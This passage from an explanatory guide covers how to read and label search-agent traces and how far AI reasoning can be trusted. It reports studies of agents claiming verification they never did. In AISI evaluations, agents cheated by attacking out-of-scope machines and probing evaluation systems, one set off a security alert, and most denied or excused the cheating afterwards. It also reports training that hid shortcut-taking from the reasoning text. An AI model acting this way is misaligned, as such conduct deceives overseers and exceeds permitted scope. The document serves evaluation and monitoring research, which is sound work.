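The queries in the invented trace are fine, but the thoughts about the results are flawed. The same seems to be true of real search agents, at least small ones. Zhou and colleagues scored three of the links in traces from Search-R1 and similar models. For two of them, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score pairs of neighbouring blocks 1 or 0. For the third, between the last thought and the answer, a program checked whether the answer appeared word for word in that thought.

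These results are for a version of Search-R1 with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), tested on two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains mostly questions about a single fact, while HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference | 48.0% | 43.3% |
| Query follows from the thought | 93.5% | 81.7% |
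| Next thought uses the results | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Answer appears in the last thought | 80.8% | 77.4% |

The weakest link is between the results and the next thought. Zhou and colleagues found that queries usually failed the check because the think block hadn't mentioned them, not because they were illogical.

Accuracy was a poor guide to any of this. Another version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for keeping to the right format, scored slightly higher on Natural Questions, at 48.8%. But its thoughts used the search results only 24.1% of the time, and its answer appeared in the last thought only 3.2% of the time. The traces showed that this was because the model often received a set of passages and searched again without discussing them. It tended to continue until it reached the search limit and had to answer.

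These percentages are probably too high. Zhou and colleagues define a sound thought as a valid summary of, or deduction from, the passages, but they instruct the judging model to check only whether the reasoning "considers" them. In step 3 of the invented trace, the model considers the career summary but gets it wrong, so the step might well score 1. Step 4 would certainly pass the word-for-word check, because that check doesn't use the passages. The word-for-word check can also be too strict, because an answer fails if the last thought expresses it in other words.

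Papers often include a trace or two in full, and one in Zhou and colleagues is fairly typical. The question is what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The first search returns a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. In its next thought, the model writes that there is no information about the husband. It sends the same query again and then answers "partner".

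The appendix correctly presents this as a thought that contradicts the retrieved evidence, but the five questions reveal other problems. The second query is a duplicate. The answer doesn't follow from the last thought, in which the model had found nothing. The biography describes Walter, the son, as a "partner", so the model has probably given his title to the wrong man in the family.

A printed example like this proves that the behaviour occurs. It also lets readers see what a label means in practice and decide whether they would have applied it. It can't show that most failures look like this one, and the model made so many mistakes at once here that the example doesn't illustrate any of them clearly.

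### Failures a program can count

A reader can identify some failures without using judgement. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two small models (three and seven billion parameters) to search, and rewarded only exact-match answers. They ran both on seven sets of questions and counted the runs in which the agent never searched, repeated a query, or made an invalid search (one with broken tags or a blank query).

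About 23% of the smaller model's runs had at least one of these faults, and they went much worse than the others.

| | Smaller model, faulty runs | Smaller model, other runs | Larger model, faulty runs | Larger model, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 43% | 64% | 37% | 68% |
| Final answer is correct | 20% | 52% | 17% | 57% |

The gaps are easy to overinterpret. An agent that never searches retrieves nothing, so some of the difference in the first row exists by definition. Hard questions could also cause both repeated queries and wrong answers, in which case the repetition would not be causing the errors. "Contains the answer" is also an easy criterion to meet, and the invented trace meets it because the career summary contains the word "Orsholm".

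Among the smaller model's runs that never retrieved the answer, only a third showed any of these faults, as did a fifth of the larger model's. In most of the failed searches, the agent sent well-formed queries, didn't repeat itself and still didn't find the answer. A program that counts duplicates and broken tags will catch some bad runs with little effort, but someone still needs to read the traces that pass its checks.

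Wang, Wei and colleagues then trained the same models in two stages, rewarding them first for retrieving text that contained the answer and then for answering correctly. For the smaller model, the share of faulty runs fell from 23% to 7%. But when Zhou and colleagues later scored the resulting model on their own measures, its thoughts used the search results only 18% of the time on Natural Questions and 8% on HotpotQA.

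### Where the first error sits

Short traces from small models are easy to check step by step. A deep-research agent's trace is harder to check because the agent may search the web for a hundred steps before it writes up its findings, and a mistake can be many steps away from its consequences.

Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by running three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 465 questions, with each model in two scaffolds. They divided every trace into *spans*, stretches of work towards one local goal, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed spans that might contain errors. Human experts then read the whole trace and accepted, changed or added to the proposals. A span counted as an error if the agent introduced, relied on or finalized a mistaken or unsupported judgement there, and the judgement affected the path to the answer.

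The experts found at least one error in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. Roughly 500 runs therefore reached a correct answer despite a faulty step. The experts could see the reference answer as they worked, so they could tell which runs had failed and may have looked harder at those. That might exaggerate the difference between the two figures, but it can hardly explain why so many successful runs had errors.

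Only 2.9% of the spans in which an agent was searching contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those in which it was choosing between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it was writing the final answer. This partly follows from the definition of an error, since an agent that is only searching hasn't committed to anything. Still, it suggests that a reader with little time can start where the agent settles on something and work backwards.

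One of the published cases shows why working backwards matters. The agent had to find the total points scored in a snooker match, using clues that included the breaks each player made, the year the loser turned professional and the date of the referee's promotion. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel. The most obvious mistake is in the seventh of eight spans, where the agent used the year Zhao turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser. But the experts placed the first error in the first span, where the agent adopted this match before checking it against the clues. Between these two errors, it spent three spans looking up the referee, which would have been reasonable if the match had been the right one.

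The general problem in this trace is that the agent picks a candidate too early and then looks for facts that fit. Wang, Feng and colleagues asked language models to find the errors in the trace, and most of the models flagged mainly the seventh span. A reader who did the same might miss the general problem and conclude that the agent confuses winners with losers.

In another case the agent gets the right answer. It has to find the title of an essay on a nineteenth-century war by a historian who later gave seven talks on the siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent hands the search to a second agent, which reports that the historian Alexis Peri matches and lists seven talks. The trace contains no searches by this second agent, and several of the talks aren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepts the report anyway and adds that it has verified the other clues. It repeats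 in its final answer that it has confirmed everything.

The second agent may have searched without the log recording it, in which case its claim would be unsupported by the record rather than invented. The main agent's statement that everything had been verified would still go well beyond the evidence it had. The experts marked three spans as errors, but many of the model readers marked none. Wang, Feng and colleagues suspect that the correct answer influenced the models. People probably have the same weakness, so it's a good idea to finish reading a trace before looking at its mark.

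### Well-organized failures and messy successes

The links in a trace can all look good even when the answer is wrong. Sang and colleagues looked systematically for what such traces have in common. They converted each trace into a graph in which each query is a point. An arrow runs from one query to a later one if the agent used something from the first query's results in the second. Arrows also run to the answer from the queries whose results support it.

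They then scored each graph on whether the evidence had the right shape for the question, whether the constraints lay on the path to the answer, and how much the agent relied on facts that came from neither the question nor its searches. The right shape is several results that each bear directly on the answer when the constraints are parallel, and a single focused chain when they are sequential.

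Across 1,350 runs by five agents, higher scores usually went with correct answers. Sang and colleagues examined 100 exceptions, of which 68 were wrong answers with high scores and 32 were right answers with low scores.

Some of the agents that scored well but answered wrongly had committed to an answer too early, like the one in the snooker case. In one run, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then searched methodically for facts about them and found ones that contradicted the question. The graph looked excellent because the agent had worked through the constraints in good order. Other agents missed the correct evidence.

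Low-scoring correct runs mostly involved *over-searching*, in which an agent sent many nearly identical queries and its support for the answer was spread thinly across them. This wastes time and money, but the answer still has some support, so a reader who only wants to know whether to believe it can overlook the problem. A smaller group of agents used a *prior-knowledge shortcut*, answering from something they had learned in training without checking it.

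The split of 68 to 32 is weak evidence of how common these behaviours are. Sang and colleagues picked the runs because score and outcome disagreed, and the mix depends on how accurate the agents were. The least accurate agent, which was right 18% of the time, produced 32 of the 68 wrong answers but only one of the 32 right ones. A language model labelled the runs, and its instructions allowed only two explanations for a high-scoring wrong answer and two for a low-scoring right one, apart from "uncertain". The audit was therefore unlikely to discover a new type of failure.

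### When a source states the wrong answer

An agent can also do everything properly and fail because a page is wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research questions designed around this problem. For each question, the searchable collection contains two separate sets of records from which an agent can work out the right answer, although no single document states it. A second version of the collection adds one document, an ordinary-looking summary that states a wrong answer outright.

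For one question, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It can work out from certificate entries and delivery logs that this was Brindle Components. The extra document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Gave the false answer to questions it had solved without it |
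|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

These drops are enormous, but the test is harsh because the agent can read the false answer in a single sentence, while it needs several steps to work out the true one. On the real web, someone has often stated the right answer plainly too.

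These failures are hard for a reader to spot because most of the links between steps hold. The query follows from the thought, the next thought uses the passage, and the answer follows from that thought. "Orison Fabrication" even counts as a supported answer in the sense used so far, because it appears on a retrieved page. To find the fault, the reader has to check whether any other page the agent retrieved contradicts the one it relied on. If several pages agree, it also helps to check whether they share a source, because copies of the same trade review add no independent evidence.

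There are two quite different ways to fall for the false document. The agent may stop before it retrieves the records that refute it, or it may retrieve them and not use them. *DRNoise* expresses this as

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1,$$

where $d$ is the chance that the agent gives the false answer and $r$ is the chance that it retrieves a refutation before it stops. The chance of giving the false answer is $\delta_0$ if the agent hasn't retrieved a refutation and $\delta_1$ if it has.

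Two imaginary agents both give the false answer 95% of the time when they haven't seen a refutation. The first retrieves a refutation in only 20% of its runs, and gives the false answer in 20% of those. The second retrieves a refutation in 90% of its runs, but still gives the false answer in 78% of those. Both give the false answer in about 80% of all runs, so an outcome score can't distinguish them. A reader can tell them apart by checking whether the refuting records are in the trace. The first agent needs to search for longer, and the second needs to compare what it has already found.

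In the traces, runs that ended in the false answer tended to have shorter searches and to cover fewer of the records, but in some of them the agent had already retrieved the decisive records.

A single late delivery is enough to rule out Orison, but the agent can show that the answer is Brindle only by checking the remaining suppliers too. A reader should be suspicious of a trace in which the agent eliminates one candidate and then accepts another without checking the rest.

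### If the answer from memory is right

It's fair to ask why support matters when the answer is correct. If a model learned in training where Ida Marck died, making it look the fact up wastes time and money. People often answer from memory, and we don't usually call that a failure.

Sang and colleagues tested their measure of reliance on prior knowledge by itself. When they compared a correct and a wrong run by the same agent on BrowseComp, the correct run had relied less on prior knowledge about 71% of the time, as expected. On 25 questions with parallel constraints from another benchmark, DeepSearchQA, the figure was only 31%, so the correct runs had tended to rely on it more. That result may not hold elsewhere because the set is small, but it suggests that answering from memory is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

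But the agent gets the same mark whether it remembered "Orsholm", guessed it or misread a page about an office, and someone deciding whether to trust the agent on a new question needs to know which it was. A remembered fact will probably still be right tomorrow, unless it's the kind that changes, while an agent that guessed may be wrong about the next architect.

It makes sense to judge an agent's answer separately from its claim to have verified that answer. In the invented trace, the agent tells the user that "the sources confirm" the place of death. That claim is false even though Orsholm is correct, and a user who believes it will see no need to check. If the agent had written "I couldn't find this, but I believe it was Orsholm", it would have given the same answer from the same evidence without misleading anyone.

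Memory often shows in a trace, most clearly when the agent uses a name, date or web address before it has appeared in any passage. If the first query had been "Ida Marck Orsholm death", the model must have got both the name and the town from somewhere other than its searches. Sang and colleagues mark such details as prior knowledge. They aren't faults in themselves. If an agent recalls a likely answer and then finds a page that confirms it, the answer is supported, and the search is usually shorter.

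It also helps to know how many of the questions a model can answer from memory. Wang, Wei and colleagues quote results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering without search. It got 41% right on the trivia set TriviaQA, but only 13% on Natural Questions and 3% on MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together. When a model answers a trivia question correctly without support from its search results, it may well have known the answer. That is much less likely on MuSiQue, so a reader should look harder there for a guess or for a fact remembered partway along the chain.

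When it matters, an evaluator can ask the same model the question several times with the search tool switched off. If the model gives a different town each time, the right answer was probably luck. If it answers "Orsholm" every time, it either has memorized the fact or always makes the same guess, and asking about a few other architects from the region should help show which.

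## What the record omits and how far written reasoning can be believed

Search traces often omit some of what the agent read or wrote, although the five questions for reading them assume they are complete. A reader who doesn't notice an omission tends to blame the agent for it. Even in a complete trace, what a model writes before it acts may not be what led it to act.

### Gaps in the record

Written reasoning is often missing because the provider withholds it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cite proprietary concerns for hiding the raw text from users. OpenAI's o1 sometimes gave users a cleaned-up summary instead, while DeepSeek published the full reasoning of its R1 model. If a summary doesn't mention a shortcut, the reader can't tell whether the model never wrote about one or the summary left it out.

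Outside evaluators sometimes get better access to a model's reasoning than customers, but access can vary even between models from one company. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers could read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't have full access to that of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

Some models also skip the reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 uses *adaptive reasoning*, varying how much it writes before each action and sometimes writing nothing. In a log, this can look exactly like reasoning that the provider withheld. Billing records may help distinguish the two, because providers charge for reasoning tokens even when they hide them. A charge for 3,000 reasoning tokens next to an empty think block shows that the model wrote reasoning that was hidden, although Kambhampati and colleagues note that this kind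 of billing is hard to audit.

The instructions in the record may also be incomplete, since the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider each supply some of them. These instructions can conflict. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues collected, a benchmark's instructions about when to abstain clashed with the scaffold's prompts and lowered accuracy. A reader with only the benchmark's instructions would see an agent guessing when it had been told not to.

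Tool output is long, so scaffolds and logging software often cut it. If the log keeps only the first 500 characters of each page, it may lose the sentence in the obituary that gives Marck's place of death, and a supported answer will look like a guess. If the scaffold instead shortens pages before the model reads them but the log stores them whole, the agent can seem to ignore evidence that it never received. The log should store the text exactly as the model received it, or at least mark the cuts.

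Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include what the grader received, its grading instructions and its decision. Without these, a reader who sees sound steps but a score of zero can't tell whether the answer was wrong, the matching rule was too strict or the reference answer was out of date.

Some gaps are deliberate, because developers and benchmark creators may not want to publish logs that reveal trade secrets, private data or answers that could end up in a model's training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymizing the logs or giving access only to independent evaluators. That seems reasonable, but outsiders then have to trust the people who had access.

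### What each question needs

Few questions need the whole record. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the agent's steps may be enough for exploring what it can do. To classify a shortcut as cheating, however, a reader also needs every instruction and constraint. The table shows which parts of the record are needed for the questions that trace readers ask most.

| Question | What the record must contain | Likely mistake without it |
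|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do this at all? | Every action and its result | Crediting the agent with work that something else did |
| Is the answer supported? | The question, the queries, and the tool results as the model received them | Calling a supported answer a guess |
| Did the agent break a rule? | All instructions from the benchmark, scaffold and provider, and every action | Blaming the agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it |
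| Was the mark right? | The submission, the reference answer, and the grader's instructions and decision | Counting a marking error as a failure of the agent |
| Does a habit go with failure? | The outcome of every run, including runs that ended early | Mistaking a habit found in all runs for a cause of failure |
| Why did the agent do it? | The raw reasoning for that step, or a note that the model wrote none or the provider withheld it | Taking a blank as a sign that the agent had nothing to hide |

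It's best to check this on two or three traces before reading the rest. A missing tool result is easy to fix by changing the logging and running the agent again, but not after someone has spent a week labelling the old traces.

### The hint experiment

Even when the record includes all the reasoning, that reasoning may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect what actually led to the action or answer. For example, an agent might remember from training that Marck died in Orsholm, then find an obituary that confirms it and write that it learned the town from the obituary. The obituary supports the answer, but the reasoning is unfaithful because the agent already knew the town.

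A reader usually can't check whether the written reasoning mentions what led to the answer, because nobody knows what did. The hint experiment addresses this by introducing a possible cause. The experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with added text that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

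Some switches happen by chance, so the experiment also needs a comparison without the hint. Suppose that 40 answers out of 100 switch to the suggested option when the hint is there, and that 4 would have switched to it anyway on a second attempt. The hint then accounts for about 36 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of these, the model disclosed what had influenced it about a third of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

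Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that a suggested answer could significantly shift a model's answers without being mentioned in its reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. Some of these models used the hint but wrote "I don't see any hints in this question".

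It is less clear what a model's silence about a hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This has some merit, since every explanation leaves things out. A model might use the hint only to decide which option to check first and then work through that option properly, in which case its written steps would be incomplete but true. A model that denies having seen the hint has written something false, and a reader should treat that as much worse than an omission.

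This may also be an unusually harsh test of written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that most tests of this kind use simple question answering. The tests also don't distinguish between what a model has to write down to solve a problem and what it tends to write down. A model can copy a hint without writing out any reasoning. An agent that has to plan twenty steps is more likely to need to write its reasoning down, so evidence about agents is more useful here than evidence about hints.

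### Agents that broke the rules without discussing it

AISI published such evidence in July 2026. In its cybersecurity evaluations, an agent has to find a *flag*, a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, by exploiting security weaknesses or taking compiled programs apart. AISI counted an action as cheating if the agent broke the task's rules or went outside its scope as a shortcut to the goal, even without any sign that it intended to deceive. Without being prompted to cheat, the agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the flag.

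A language model read each trace, including the reasoning, and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. The researchers revised its instructions several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's charts.

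| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | What its reasoning showed about the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | Not analysed, because AISI lacked full access |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | Not analysed, because AISI lacked full access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | No sign of it in 40% of cases |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | No reasoning at all in 87% of cases |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | In some cases, it recognized the rule and made an exception |

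The ranking is uncertain. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 runs out of 475, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and more if many of those runs repeated the same tasks. If the other OpenAI models had a similar number of runs, chance could easily explain the differences between the three. The labelling model also had less reasoning to read for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed more of their cheating.

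The figures for reasoning are more useful to a trace reader. Someone who looked for cheating only in the text before each action would have missed at least 40% of the cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87% for Opus 4.7. The true shares could be higher, because the labelling model also read the reasoning and would have spotted cheating more easily when the agent discussed it openly.

The 40% and the 87% mean different things, though. Opus 4.7 usually wrote nothing before the action, so there was no account to believe or disbelieve. GPT-5.6 Sol did write something, but in 40% of cases what it wrote did not indicate that the action was against the rules. The percentages don't show whether it was hiding the fact or simply didn't treat the rule as relevant.

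Reasoning about a rule didn't always stop an agent from breaking it. The Decoder describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a cluster API, an interface for controlling a group of computers, would violate the rules, then took a different prohibited action. A reader who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the agent was being careful.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably admit to it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks could sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. A later answer is also just text from the model, and it has even less connection to the action than the reasoning that came before it.

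In one run, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on a service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. Records kept outside the scaffold, such as network logs, don't depend on what the model writes. They are worth keeping with the traces when agents in an evaluation could do damage.

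### How training changes what models write

Reasoning that was informative in last year's model may not be in this year's, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. To estimate how large this effect can be, Google analysed a small existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

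Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

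Anyone who tracked the problem by counting those words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects the number of shortcuts, there were roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but it used far fewer of the telltale words.

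In a comparable run after Google had removed the pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

Other pressures in training can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs on open models, some of which included a *KL penalty*, a standard part of many training methods that discourages a model from drifting too far from the text it originally produced. With the penalty, the models learned to take shortcuts while writing reasoning about solving the problem. One possible explanation is that the original model would have written about an honest attempt, so the penalty kept the models writing about one even after they had stopped making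 it. This is worse for a reader than silence, because the reasoning describes work the models didn't do.

Korbak and colleagues list other ways reasoning could become less informative. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward readable reasoning, so with enough of it the text may drift away from ordinary English. Training a model to make its final answers look good may also affect its reasoning, because the same parameters often produce both. Even using the reasoning to find and fix loopholes can make it less informative over several rounds of training, because the loopholes that survive are the ones that models don't write about. New kinds of models might do their intermediate work in numbers and never turn it into words.

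*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative reasoning made their behaviour easier to predict from that reasoning, whether or not it had become less informative beforehand. Nobody has yet established how well the improvement holds up under further training or in a model that adapts to avoid detection.

A trace reader should find out, where possible, whether the developer trained on the written reasoning. A result about one model's faithfulness is weak evidence about its successor's.

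### The dispute over reading reasoning as thought

Some researchers think it is a mistake to read this text as a record of thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer to call it "intermediate tokens". They agree that models often do better when they produce such text before answering, but they dispute that a user can learn from it how the model reached its answer.

Their best evidence comes from small models trained on mazes together with the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check whether the steps a model wrote were valid and led to the path it gave. Valid steps correlated only loosely with correct paths, especially on mazes unlike those in training. The researchers then trained other models on data in which they had swapped the steps between mazes, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. These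 models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps.

The length of the reasoning was also misleading. A model trained on complicated mazes sometimes wrote extremely long sequences of steps when the researchers gave it a space with no walls, where the path is trivial. Long reasoning therefore should not be taken as a sign of a hard question or careful work.

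The maze findings may be relevant to search agents, even though a maze model has no reason to use words as people do. The same group found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, which had already learned ordinary language, to answer questions. Training on incorrect intermediate steps followed by correct answers gave better results than training on correct steps. They also found that showing people a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to trust its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Trace readers are presumably affected in the same way, which is a reason to look at what an agent retrieved before reading what it wrote about it.

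Korbak and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Information can move from earlier layers to later ones, but a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which the model uses as working memory. Because the model learned from human writing, it mostly uses words in their ordinary senses.

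This argument applies only to tasks hard enough that a model needs to write out its reasoning. On easier tasks, it may do so from habit, but it doesn't have to. Searching the web for a leaked flag or answering "Orsholm" from memory takes very little reasoning, so a model may be able to take such shortcuts without writing about them. Even on a hard task, the text may contain only some of the reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues accept that the incriminating part could be missing.

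They also note that models that exploited flaws in their training or followed malicious instructions on a website have often said so openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". These examples show that written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, but they can't show how often it fails to, because they only include cases where it succeeded.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The maze experiments show that intermediate text can improve a model's answers without meaning anything to a reader, but not that it is meaningless in every model. Korbak and colleagues never claim that such text is complete, and a chain of steps that is invalid as an argument can still be a good guide to what the agent will do next.

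They differ more sharply over what to do in the meantime. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) calls it "unwise to depend on the intermediate tokens" for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is better evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computations. Korbak and colleagues would use them as one layer of protection among several. For an evaluator, the practical test is whether the reasoning helps predict an agent's behaviour better than the task and actions alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* ranks a lack of such information as the most serious monitoring failure, ahead of reasoning that is hard to understand and readers who misjudge clear reasoning. On that test, the AISI results support reading the text without relying on it, since GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave some sign of the cheating in 60% of cases.

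### What was done, and why

A sensible rule is to treat tool calls and their results as a record of what the agent did, and written reasoning as a clue to why. Even Kambhampati and colleagues exempt the calls and results from their criticism, because these have to mean something outside the model. In a recorded search, for example, the search engine received the query and returned the passages shown, whatever the model wrote before or afterwards.

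Reasoning is stronger evidence when it counts against the agent. If an agent writes that it will look for the answer key and then opens it, there is little doubt about what it was doing. If it writes only "Let me look at the folder" before opening the key, that wording is weak evidence that it found the key by accident. Korbak and colleagues likewise argue that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't by itself provide strong evidence that a model is safe.

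Motives still matter because, as Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog, a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices it and goes ahead. To tell the two apart, Anthropic's researchers consider what the model seemed to believe and what else it could have done. They treat the written reasoning cautiously and look at how the behaviour changed in similar runs or when they removed part of the setup. Rerunning an agent from an edited step is a more direct version of the same check.

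In the earlier trace, the agent treated Marck's office in Orsholm as the place of death. The tool calls and their results are enough to show that the agent falsely claimed to have confirmed this. The thought "Marck died in Orsholm" suggests that the agent had misread the career summary, but the model could have written the same thought if it had remembered the town from training and used the summary as a pretext. A careful reviewer would record the false claim as a finding and the misreading as a guess.

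## Sorting observations into categories that different readers apply alike

Before a reader can count notes such as "says it confirmed the town, but didn't" and report a finding, they have to decide which notes describe the same thing, and a second reader might decide differently. Trace readers therefore write a *codebook*, a set of definitions for assigning labels. Much of the method comes from social scientists, who have long used codebooks to analyse interviews.

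### From notes to definitions

Readers don't need categories for the first batch of traces. Dubois and colleagues suggest noting patterns and where they occurred, since the reader will have to find the passages again. Notes are more useful if they describe what the model did before explaining it. A second reader can check the note "wrote 'the sources confirm' after a search that returned a tourist page" against the trace, but can only agree or disagree with the note "overconfident".

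The reader then groups the notes that seem to describe the same behaviour and defines each group. An entry for the false claim in the lighthouse trace might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | False confirmation |
| Definition | The agent writes that its sources confirm a claim, and nothing it retrieved supports that claim |
| Positive example | "The sources confirm that Marck died in Orsholm", when the sources mention only an office there |
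| Negative example | "Marck died in Orsholm. I should confirm this", which is unsupported but doesn't report a confirmation |
| Boundary rule | Hedged wording, such as "the sources suggest", doesn't count |

A category's negative example and boundary rule prevent more disagreements than its positive example, which readers rarely argue about, because they deal with near misses. Kirgis and colleagues excluded near misses from their definition of a customer-service agent that gives in to persuasion. The customer has to ask for something the policy forbids and press for it, and the agent has to grant it. If an agent cancels a booking by mistake before the customer has applied any pressure, it has broken the policy, but the label doesn't apply.

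A codebook also needs an "other" label. Without one, readers will squeeze a new behaviour into the nearest category, and nobody will notice that a category is missing. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation with each "other", which can suggest new categories.

At least two people should then test the definitions by independently labeling a fresh batch of traces. If they disagree a lot, they discuss the cases, rewrite the definitions and try again on another fresh batch.

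### What gets a label

Readers can't agree on labels unless they are labelling the same thing, so the codebook has to specify whether they label a step, a span of several steps or the whole trace. Dubois and colleagues labelled whole traces for refusals in cybersecurity tasks, using four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). An agent may refuse at first and then comply, so a reader who stopped at the first refusal couldn't have told a partial refusal from a critical one.

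How common a category appears depends on whether readers count runs or queries. Suppose ten runs contain 200 queries, and all 30 repeated queries come from one run. Repetition then occurs in 10% of runs but makes up 15% of queries. Either figure is fine as long as the codebook specifies which one to report.

A single run may contain several errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes, labels each error as a separate event. Annotators mark where it first occurs and, if the trace shows it, where the agent recognizes it and where it recovers. If the same error returns after a confirmed recovery, it counts as a new event, so an agent that mistakes the restorer for the architect, corrects itself and then repeats the mistake has made two errors. Without that rule, one reader might count two errors and another a single long one.

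If each run gets only one label, the codebook needs a rule for which error counts. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a failed run with a successful run on the same task and treats the first action that differs as the decisive one. Two readers using this rule will nearly always pick the same step, but that step may not be the one that caused the failure. For example, if an agent looks up one extra flight and later cancels the wrong booking, the run would get its label for the lookup.

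In their statistics for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks of τ-bench, each mismatch with the reference in the number of database changes went with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% for each mismatch in the number of lookups. Part of that gap arises because τ-bench grades the final state of the database. Still, picking the first wrong change would probably be more informative here than picking the first difference.

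A third option is to allow several labels per run, which means readers have to measure their agreement separately for each label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels because failures often have several interacting causes, and it warns against treating an automated label as a definitive explanation.

### Two codebooks and how people made them

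The best-known codebook for agent failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents work together, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. In a study of seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, six expert annotators developed the categories from the traces instead of starting with a finished list, an approach social scientists call *grounded theory*. They refined the categories over repeated rounds of comparing labels and ended with 14 failure modes in three groups.

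The first group covers faults in how people specified the system, such as never telling the agents when to stop. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of the other two. In a case of misalignment between agents, a round of mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In a case of poor verification, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A third case, in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint, didn't fit any single MAST category cleanly, so a reader without an "other" label would have had to force it into one.

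MAST's annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A score of 0.88 is very high, but the annotators had spent a long time working out the definitions together, so it doesn't show how well a newcomer would do with the written codebook alone.

Expert readers don't always agree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators reached a kappa of only 0.398, using a version for more than two readers, on one category: whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other. That category covers failures ranging from giving incomplete information to assuming a mapping without checking it, so it may have been too broad.

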